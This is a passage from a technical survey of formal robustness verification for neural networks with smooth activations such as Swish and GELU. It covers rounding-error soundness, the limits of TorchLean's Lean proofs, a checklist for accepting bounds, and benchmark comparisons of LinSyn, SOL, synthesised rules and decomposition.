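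For ordinary networks the allowance can be modest. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n products to roughly

n · u · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

whatever order the computer adds them in, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 10, this gives 0.0005. The true error is usually much smaller because individual errors partly cancel. Still, the worst case is hundreds of times LinSyn's margin, so making the activation's margin larger would not be enough to cover it.

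Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard, and they expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment. Widening every neuron's interval by the allowance above would avoid that search. This method still requires a known precision, no overflow, and no convolution routine that replaces the sum with a different algorithm. For networks with huge weights that cancel, the allowance would be so large that the verifier would correctly return "unknown". If the deployment always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic with the same order, precision and rounding is practically sound without any allowance.

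The size of the certified margin also matters. In the two-neuron network, the score difference stayed above 0.238, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger than any likely rounding error. But a verifier that uses branch and bound stops as soon as its bound is positive, so the bound may be tiny. Proving that the difference exceeds 0.001 instead of zero leaves some room for rounding error. Running the deployed network with different batch sizes and processors shows whether the scores vary by more than 0.001.

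Activation functions add another error. George and colleagues note that the floating-point standard, IEEE 754, does not specify the exact results of functions such as exp and tanh, so two machines that follow the standard can return different values. For one activation function in single precision, the user can test every input. The interval [−1, 3.5] contains about 2.1 billion single-precision numbers, and a graphics card can evaluate the sigmoid at all of them in seconds. If the line, computed in double precision, is on the correct side of every value, the bound holds for that function on that machine.

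### Errors in the solver and the code around it

The script that connects the programs is probably more likely to cause errors than the solver, since fewer people use it. If the script swapped the ends of the interval, dReal would search for an x with 3.5 ≤ x ≤ −1. No such x exists, so dReal would correctly return "unsat" for every line, including lines that are not valid bounds.

The lookup for synthesised rules allows a similar mistake. It should round l = −1.3 down to −1.5. But dividing −1.3 by the box size, 0.25, gives −5.2, and in many programming languages converting this to an integer gives −5, which corresponds to −1.25. The verifier would then use a rule that has not been proved for this interval.

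Running invalid bounds through the same script exposes the first mistake. For example, the script must reject the unshifted sigmoid line, 0.2043x + 0.5111. The lookup needs separate tests with negative numbers.

A proof certificate is a record that lets a much simpler program recheck the result, which reduces the amount of code the user has to trust. For a proof by interval arithmetic, the list of discarded regions can serve as the certificate. The checker confirms that the regions cover the interval without gaps and evaluates each one once. On [2.375, 3.5], for example, the raised sigmoid line is never below 1.0123 and the sigmoid is never above 0.9707, so that region passes. The whole proof takes about 2,800 such comparisons with plain interval arithmetic. The checker needs no optimiser or pruning rules, but it needs outward rounding and correct bounds on the sigmoid's values.

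### TorchLean and what its theorems cover

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a small program, has checked every step of the proof, so an error outside the kernel can't create a false theorem. TorchLean brings neural networks and bound propagation into the proof assistant Lean. An outside verifier can search for good bounds and save them as a certificate. The search needn't be correct, because Lean code recomputes each neuron's bounds from those of earlier neurons.

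Only some parts of this process have theorems behind them:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds through a graph of supported operations, over the real numbers | theorem |
| The upper line for ReLU on every interval | theorem |
| CROWN's linear bounds for two-layer networks | theorem |
| "If the checker accepts, the bounds hold" | theorem, if the rule for each operation is sound |
| Rules for exp, log, tanh and sigmoid in that theorem | assumption |
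| Single-precision +, −, ×, ÷, √, min and max in Lean's software model | theorem, without overflow or invalid values |
| Arithmetic on real processors and graphics cards | executed code |
| Search for the best slopes, and branch and bound | outside programs |

The first three theorems in the table concern exact real numbers. The second and third are in TorchLean's *Soundness of affine relaxations (CROWN / LiRPA)*, and a separate module has proofs for the individual rules of α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN. The code that runs is separate from the proofs. According to TorchLean's *Runtime CROWN operators*, that code includes the ReLU lines and interval rules for sigmoid, tanh, sine and cosine.

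For smooth activation functions, the fifth row matters most. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* explicitly assumes that the rules for exp, log, tanh and sigmoid are sound. LinSyn, SOL and the synthesised rules prove inequalities of this kind, but outside Lean. Combining one of them with TorchLean would give a machine-checked argument about the network, but the bounds on the activation function would still rely on dReal, IbexOpt or the user's Lipschitz constants.

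"Checked by Lean" is also a weaker claim than "proved in Lean". George and colleagues ran 30 verification problems for handwritten digits in the competition's format. TorchLean's own CROWN bounds proved 6, and an outside α-CROWN program proved 13. They call the 6 Lean-verified, but the checker ran on ordinary double-precision numbers, which Lean's kernel can't reason about, so rounding errors inside the checker remain possible. In another example, the checker certified 318 of 360 digit images, but the classifier was linear and so had no activation function to bound.

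The software model of single precision would make the arithmetic explicit instead, but it is very slow. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in this model. A newer version of the project, described in TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, lets users prove bounds on rounding error under stated assumptions. The proofs still don't cover the code for graphics cards.

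TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* explains that, for branch-and-bound certificates imported from α,β-CROWN, Lean checks that the boxes fit together and that each one meets the stated condition for removal. The user still has to trust α,β-CROWN for the numerical bounds, unless a separate check recomputes them. The activation function can also change, since one of TorchLean's helper modules uses a polynomial approximation for the sigmoid.

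Readers can judge a claim of this kind by reading the theorem's hypotheses. The important hypothesis in the checker's main theorem is CrownTransferSound, which someone must have proved for every operation in the network. Lean's "#print axioms" command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but not its hypotheses.

### Intervals without a proof

The verifier has to detect every interval that the proof doesn't cover and use a sound fallback there. The synthesised Swish rule has limits at ±10 and a minimum width, so good test intervals are [−10, 10], [−10.1, 3] and [1, 1].

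On [1, 1] the chord's slope is 0/0, which a computer stores as NaN, "not a number". Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects an upper line when the line is below the function will accept this one. The program should accept an upper line only when the line is at or above the function.

If a user limits the number of solver calls in LinSyn's loop, the loop may reach the limit before the solver has proved the candidate bounds. Returning the last candidate at that point would be unsound, but constant bounds from interval arithmetic are safe. The program should record the source of every neuron's bounds, because a single unproved line can invalidate the certificate.

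The endpoints l and u are also computed, so rounding can make the interval slightly too narrow. The neuron's input can then fall just outside the interval, where a chord may cross the function and no longer bound it. The verifier should round l down and u up before it requests the lines.

### A checklist for accepting a bound

Random testing belongs near the top of the list because it takes little compute. The unshifted sigmoid line is below the curve on more than a quarter of [−1, 3.5], so 20 random points miss the error only about once in 700 attempts. Smaller errors are harder to find. If LinSyn's shift were too small by 10⁻⁶, the line would be unsound on a stretch only 0.01 wide. A thousand random points would miss that stretch about one time in eight, and ten thousand would almost certainly hit it. Any number of random points can miss a still smaller error, so passing the test doesn't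 prove that the bound is sound.

1. Evaluate the deployed activation at points where similar formulas differ, and match it to the formula in the proof.
2. Test the bound at ten thousand random points, at both ends of the interval and near the points of contact. Use double precision, and reject the bound if any violation is too large to be a rounding error.
3. Read the solver's answer and its premises. Count "δ-sat", a timeout or an error message as no proof, and reject Lipschitz constants that someone estimated from samples.
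4. Submit a false line through the same script and confirm that it fails.
5. Check every number the rule returns. The published GELU rule has sound lines, but its lower value is false as described.
6. Compare the stored coefficients with the proved ones at both ends of the interval.
7. Try intervals at and beyond the edges of the proved range, and confirm that every neuron has either a proved line or a sound fallback.
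8. Compare the certified margin with the rounding allowance for the deployed precision. If the margin is smaller, accept the certificate only as a statement about the real-number network.
9. If a false proof could cause harm, have a second solver or a small certificate checker repeat the proof, and write down which assumptions remain.

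## Tightness, certified inputs and running time compared

A tighter line is useful only if the verifier can prove more with it. Three evaluations test this on whole networks: Paulsen and Wang's experiments with LinSyn, a rerun of most of them with SOL, and the experiments with synthesised rules in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations*. All three use their lines in auto_LiRPA and compare the results with those from auto_LiRPA's own decomposition. The gains over decomposition are large, but in the only comparison with a tool that uses manually derived bounds for the whole function, the automatic lines did slightly worse.

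### The shared test

For each network, Paulsen and Wang drew 100 random test inputs, discarded those that the network misclassified, and tried to prove that the network classifies the rest the same way under every allowed perturbation. Each pixel may change by up to 8/255 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by up to 1/255 in CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks have four layers and the CIFAR-10 networks have five.

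They also trained three LSTMs on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The LSTMs receive each word as 64 numbers, and only the first word's numbers may change, each by up to 0.04.

None of the three evaluations reports how many inputs remained after removing the misclassified ones. One percentage point is about one input, so a difference of two or three points between methods means very little. Each combination of activation function and dataset also has only one network, so the results can't show that networks with one activation function are easier to certify than networks with another.

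Nobody ran an attack on the uncertified inputs either. If a method certifies 24% of the images, some of the other 76% may have a harmful perturbation, in which case no sound verifier could certify them. Shi and colleagues ran such attacks when they tested GenBaB, so their tables show how many more inputs a better verifier might certify.

The final check may have been weaker than necessary. Both of Paulsen and Wang's papers say that it compares separate bounds, requiring the lowest possible score of the right class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class. In the two-neuron network from the beginning, this check fails even though the same lines prove the claim when used to bound the difference of the scores. If the code follows the description, the lines could have certified more inputs than the tables show.

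### How many inputs each method certifies

The table combines the image results from all three evaluations. The SOL figures are for a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and a dash means that nobody tested the combination.

| Network | Decomposition | LinSyn | Synthesised rule | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 74% | 76% |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 70% | 73% |
| MNIST, Log Log | 0% | 24% | – | 24% |
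| MNIST, Mish | 0% | – | 28% | – |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0% | – | 11% | – |
| MNIST, AtanSq | not supported | – | 16% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 29% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, Log Log | 59% | 69% | – | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 0% | – | 29% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | not supported | – | 22% | – |

Bounding the whole function at once clearly beats decomposition here. The three automatic methods differ much less from one another. The synthesised rules are at most two points behind LinSyn on the four networks where both have results, and SOL is at most two points ahead of LinSyn. Methods that find a nearly optimal line for each neuron produce about the same certificates, however they find it.

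Biktairov and Deshmukh reran LinSyn and decomposition on the six image networks. Their rates match the original tables except for LinSyn on one network, which differs by one point. They work at the same university as Paulsen and Wang and thank them for early discussions, so the rerun isn't fully independent, but it makes a simple mistake in the original tables unlikely.

The methods compared in much the same way on CIFAR-10 at perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255, but the results were too weak for a proper analysis. Even at 1/255, the best automatic lines leave about two thirds of the images uncertified for Swish and GELU, so tight lines alone don't make these networks easy to verify.

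Neither decomposition nor the rules from *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* certified any inputs on the CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, so the paper's claim that its rules always solve more problems than decomposition is slightly too strong.

### What the output sizes measure

A certification rate counts the inputs that pass a threshold, so it can exaggerate or hide a difference in tightness. If decomposition narrowly fails on most images, slightly tighter lines could certify them all. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) mention a measure that does not fix the perturbation size, the certified lower bound, which is the largest perturbation distance within which a verifier can guarantee robustness.

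Paulsen and Wang also found that LinSyn's interval for each output score was narrower than decomposition's in nearly all cases, often by a factor of two to five.

The synthesised rules have a similar measure, the size of the output set divided by its size under decomposition:

| Function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GELU | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Mish | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| LiSHT | 0.32 | 0.09 |

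*Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* summarises this as output sets 2 to 10 times smaller, although the actual range is 1.7 to 11. It defines size as the volume of the box containing all ten scores, but that definition is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Halving each of the ten widths would divide the volume by 1,024. A volume ratio of 0.59 would mean that the average width shrank by only about 5%, which could hardly raise the certification rate for Swish from 34% to 74%. The ratios fit LinSyn's improvement in widths, so they are probably average ratios of widths, not volumes.

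LiSHT on CIFAR-10 has the largest reduction in output interval width in the table, elevenfold, but no certified images. The intervals under decomposition must have been so wide that the scores still overlapped after the reduction.

### Running time

These are the total times in seconds for all the images of a network. The rerun used a faster computer, so its times are comparable only with each other.

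| Network | Decomposition | LinSyn | Synthesised rule | Rerun: decomposition | Rerun: LinSyn | Rerun: SOL, 10⁻³ | Rerun: SOL, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 15 | 796 | 195 | 9 | 410 | 100 | 290 |
| MNIST, GELU | 359 | 814 | 289 | 230 | 430 | 100 | 310 |
| MNIST, Log Log | 38 | 867 | – | 23 | 450 | 96 | 300 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 69 | 1,077 | 300 | 35 | 550 | 150 | 340 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 1,217 | 1,163 | 419 | 700 | 580 | 150 | 400 |
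| CIFAR-10, Log Log | 98 | 717 | – | 50 | 360 | 87 | 160 |

LinSyn takes roughly 8 seconds for a digit image and 11 for a CIFAR-10 image, using up to six threads. Decomposition is 16 to 53 times faster for Swish, but for GELU on CIFAR-10, decomposition is slower than LinSyn and certifies no inputs.

GELU's formula has more elementary operations than Swish's, and decomposition computes linear bounds for each of them. That alone doesn't seem to explain the increase from 15 seconds to 359. Each additional nonlinear operation probably also needs its own input interval, and computing that interval can take another backward pass through the network. A method that treats GELU as one function needs only one interval per neuron.

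With a tolerance of 10⁻³, SOL takes 21% to 27% of LinSyn's time, which is the basis for Biktairov and Deshmukh's claim of "as low as quarter of the time". Even with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, SOL is faster than LinSyn on all six networks.

More surprisingly, SOL seems about as fast as the synthesised rules. On the four networks with results for both, the rules take 24% to 36% of LinSyn's time, and SOL takes 23% to 27%. The rules also need hours of synthesis beforehand, so on these figures there would be little reason to synthesise them.

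The comparison is unfair to the rules, though. It combines results from two experiments run on different computers, and the code for the rules did not run in parallel, whereas LinSyn's did. For the same reason, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* warns against comparing its times directly with auto_LiRPA's. Looking up a template and evaluating a short formula should take far less time than running SOL's adaptive loop, so a parallel version of the rules would probably be much faster. None of these papers reports that measurement.

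### Against hand-derived bounds

The baseline in the tables above has hand-derived bounds only for elementary operations, not for Swish or GELU as a whole. The improvement from 1% to 72% therefore doesn't mean that LinSyn's bounds are better than those an expert would derive by hand for GELU.

The ordinary LSTM provides a better test. It computes sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) and x·sigmoid(y), and the tool POPQORN has bounds designed for exactly these two products. POPQORN finds its planes by gradient descent, which makes it slow. The results on SST-2 were:

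| LSTM | Method | Certified | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid and tanh | decomposition | 93% | 37 |
| sigmoid and tanh | POPQORN | 93% | 1,517 |
| sigmoid and tanh | LinSyn | 91% or 90% | 1,074 |
| with Log Log | decomposition | 16% | 1,072 |
| with Log Log | LinSyn | 82% | 2,859 |
| with hard tanh | LinSyn | 64% | 2,300 |

Paulsen and Wang report 91% for LinSyn in the comparison with decomposition and 90% in the comparison with POPQORN, with the same running time in both. In the introduction, they describe LinSyn as at least as accurate as POPQORN, but in the table it is two or three points lower. The difference is only two or three sentences, so the methods seem about equally accurate on this network.

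Decomposition matches POPQORN's certification rate in 37 seconds and is 29 times faster than LinSyn. On this evidence, automatic synthesis has no advantage for verifying an ordinary LSTM. There was no comparison for the hard tanh version because auto_LiRPA didn't support the general maximum of two variables.

### Which formulas benefit

Paulsen and Wang attribute the LSTM result to x and y being separate variables. Decomposition loses the dependence between the two factors of Swish, but sigmoid(x) and tanh(y) have no such dependence because every combination of their values can occur.

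A small calculation confirms this but also shows that repeated variables aren't the only problem. Every input ranges over [−1, 1]. The table gives the distance between the upper and lower bounds at the centre, which is proportional to the area or volume between them. The composed bounds use the same lines for the sigmoid and planes for the product as the earlier Swish example, and the chord and midpoint tangent for each exponential.

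| Function | Composed bounds | Best bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) | 0.388 | 0.352 | 1.1 |
| x·sigmoid(x) | 0.471 | 0.231 | 2.0 |
| 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.310 | 0.027 | 11 |

For the LSTM's product, even a perfect automatic method could remove only about a tenth of the volume. LinSyn can lose some of that reduction because it fits its planes to a few samples and then shifts them. For Swish, whole-function lines halve the area on this interval and reduce it to a quarter on [−1.5, 5.5].

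Log Log has the worst ratio, although x occurs only once in its formula. Its two exponentials are strongly curved on this interval, but their curvatures mostly cancel, so Log Log itself is nearly straight. Decomposition misses this cancellation because it bounds each exponential separately and adds the errors. This explains why LinSyn raised the certification rate for the LSTM with Log Log from 16% to 82%, even though the two inputs of each product are still separate.

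So the number of times a variable occurs only partly predicts how much an automatic method will help. The method helps little when the factors have separate inputs and each already has good linear bounds. It can help a lot when a variable occurs twice, or when the formula combines sharply curved parts into a gentle curve.

The width of the intervals also matters. Decomposition certified 59% of the CIFAR-10 images for the Log Log network, only ten percentage points less than LinSyn. The gap between decomposition's two lines may be much larger than the gap between LinSyn's even on a narrow interval, but both gaps shrink roughly with the square of the interval's width. If both are tiny, the verifier may succeed with either pair of lines.

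### When a smaller area stops helping

Biktairov and Deshmukh ran SOL with tolerances of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ reduced the average width of the output intervals by only a fraction of a percent and raised the certification rate by one point on a single network, but it increased the running time by a factor of 1.8 to 3.1. By contrast, replacing decomposition with LinSyn or SOL made the output intervals two to five times narrower.

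Even the best straight lines leave a gap next to a curve. For Swish on [−2, 2], the best pair encloses an area of 3.05. A tolerance of 10⁻³ for each line adds at most 0.002 to this, or less than 0.1%. When the lines are already that close to optimal, SOL can reduce the area only slightly.

This argument fails on narrow intervals, because SOL's tolerance is an absolute area. For Swish on an interval of width 0.1 near zero, the best two lines are about 0.0006 apart, but a tolerance of 10⁻³ lets SOL shift each line by 0.01, which could leave them more than 30 times as far apart. The outputs in the experiments hardly changed, so probably either such intervals contributed little to the looseness of these networks or the code shifted the lines by less than the tolerance allows.

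SOL's pseudocode always adds the full permitted shift. Adding only the largest shortfall found in any cell is just as sound and avoids the problem.

Minimizing area therefore helps replace bad lines with good ones, but it is a poor guide to further improvement, because the line with the smallest area may be the wrong one for a particular proof. Shi and colleagues note the same limitation for the minimum-volume planes used to bound multiplication.

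König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, judge lines directly by their effect on the output. They work with functions shaped like the sigmoid and search for the points where the lines touch the curve. It would take too long to search for thousands of points separately, so they describe all of them with two numbers, a starting point and a multiplier:

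1. A tuning program called SMAC proposes the two numbers.
2. For each neuron, the verifier tries a tangent at the starting point. If the line isn't sound, the verifier multiplies the point by the multiplier and tries again.
3. The verifier computes the lower bound on the difference between the right class's score and another class's score.
4. SMAC uses the result to propose a better pair of numbers, until it has used up a fixed number of trials.

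The method repeats the search for each image, so the lines suit that image's verification problem. It improved the lower bound by 25% on average over the previous state of the art and certified some images that earlier methods could not.

The 25% isn't a direct measure of what is lost by minimising area, because CROWN, the framework that König and colleagues build on, chooses its points of contact by binary search and does not minimise the area for each neuron. Still, two numbers shared by a whole network produced a substantial gain, whereas making SOL's lines up to ten thousand times more precise changed almost nothing. Choosing slopes to suit the final output seems to offer more improvement than minimising each neuron's area more precisely.

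### How far the comparisons still apply

The figures for decomposition describe auto_LiRPA as it was in early 2022. SOL's 2023 rerun used the same decomposition and got the same 1% for GELU on digits. auto_LiRPA gained dedicated GELU bounds that year, and GenBaB later added splitting for curved functions. The 71-point gap for GELU is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting what LinSyn would add to a current verifier.

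The old figures may be more relevant for Swish and Mish, because auto_LiRPA's release notes don't name dedicated bounds for either. But even for these functions, a current version can adjust the planes for multiplication and split the intervals, which the 2022 version did not do in these tests.

None of the three evaluations compares synthesised lines with the newer GELU bounds. Shi and colleagues don't make this comparison either. They had not obtained Paulsen and Wang's code, and they consider their own work complementary because splitting can use any sound lines. Their GELU results can't be compared with LinSyn's percentages because they used different networks and training, and tested only images that plain CROWN could not certify. Gu and colleagues also did not compare the rules they obtained from language models with a hand-derived GELU baseline.

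The 2026 method of Kern and colleagues is a better starting point for a current comparison because it is largely automatic, supports adjustable slopes, and covers several activation functions that α-CROWN also supports.

Anyone could also repeat the older test with the public *Artifact* for the synthesised rules. A fair rerun would compare the synthesised rule with auto_LiRPA's current GELU bounds on the same GELU networks and images, first with fixed slopes and then with adjustable slopes and splitting. It should bound the difference between the scores, run an attack on every uncertified image, and give all methods the same hardware and time limit. With fixed slopes, the two methods should in theory give similar results, because both bound GELU with chords and tangents and differ mainly in where the tangent touches the curve.
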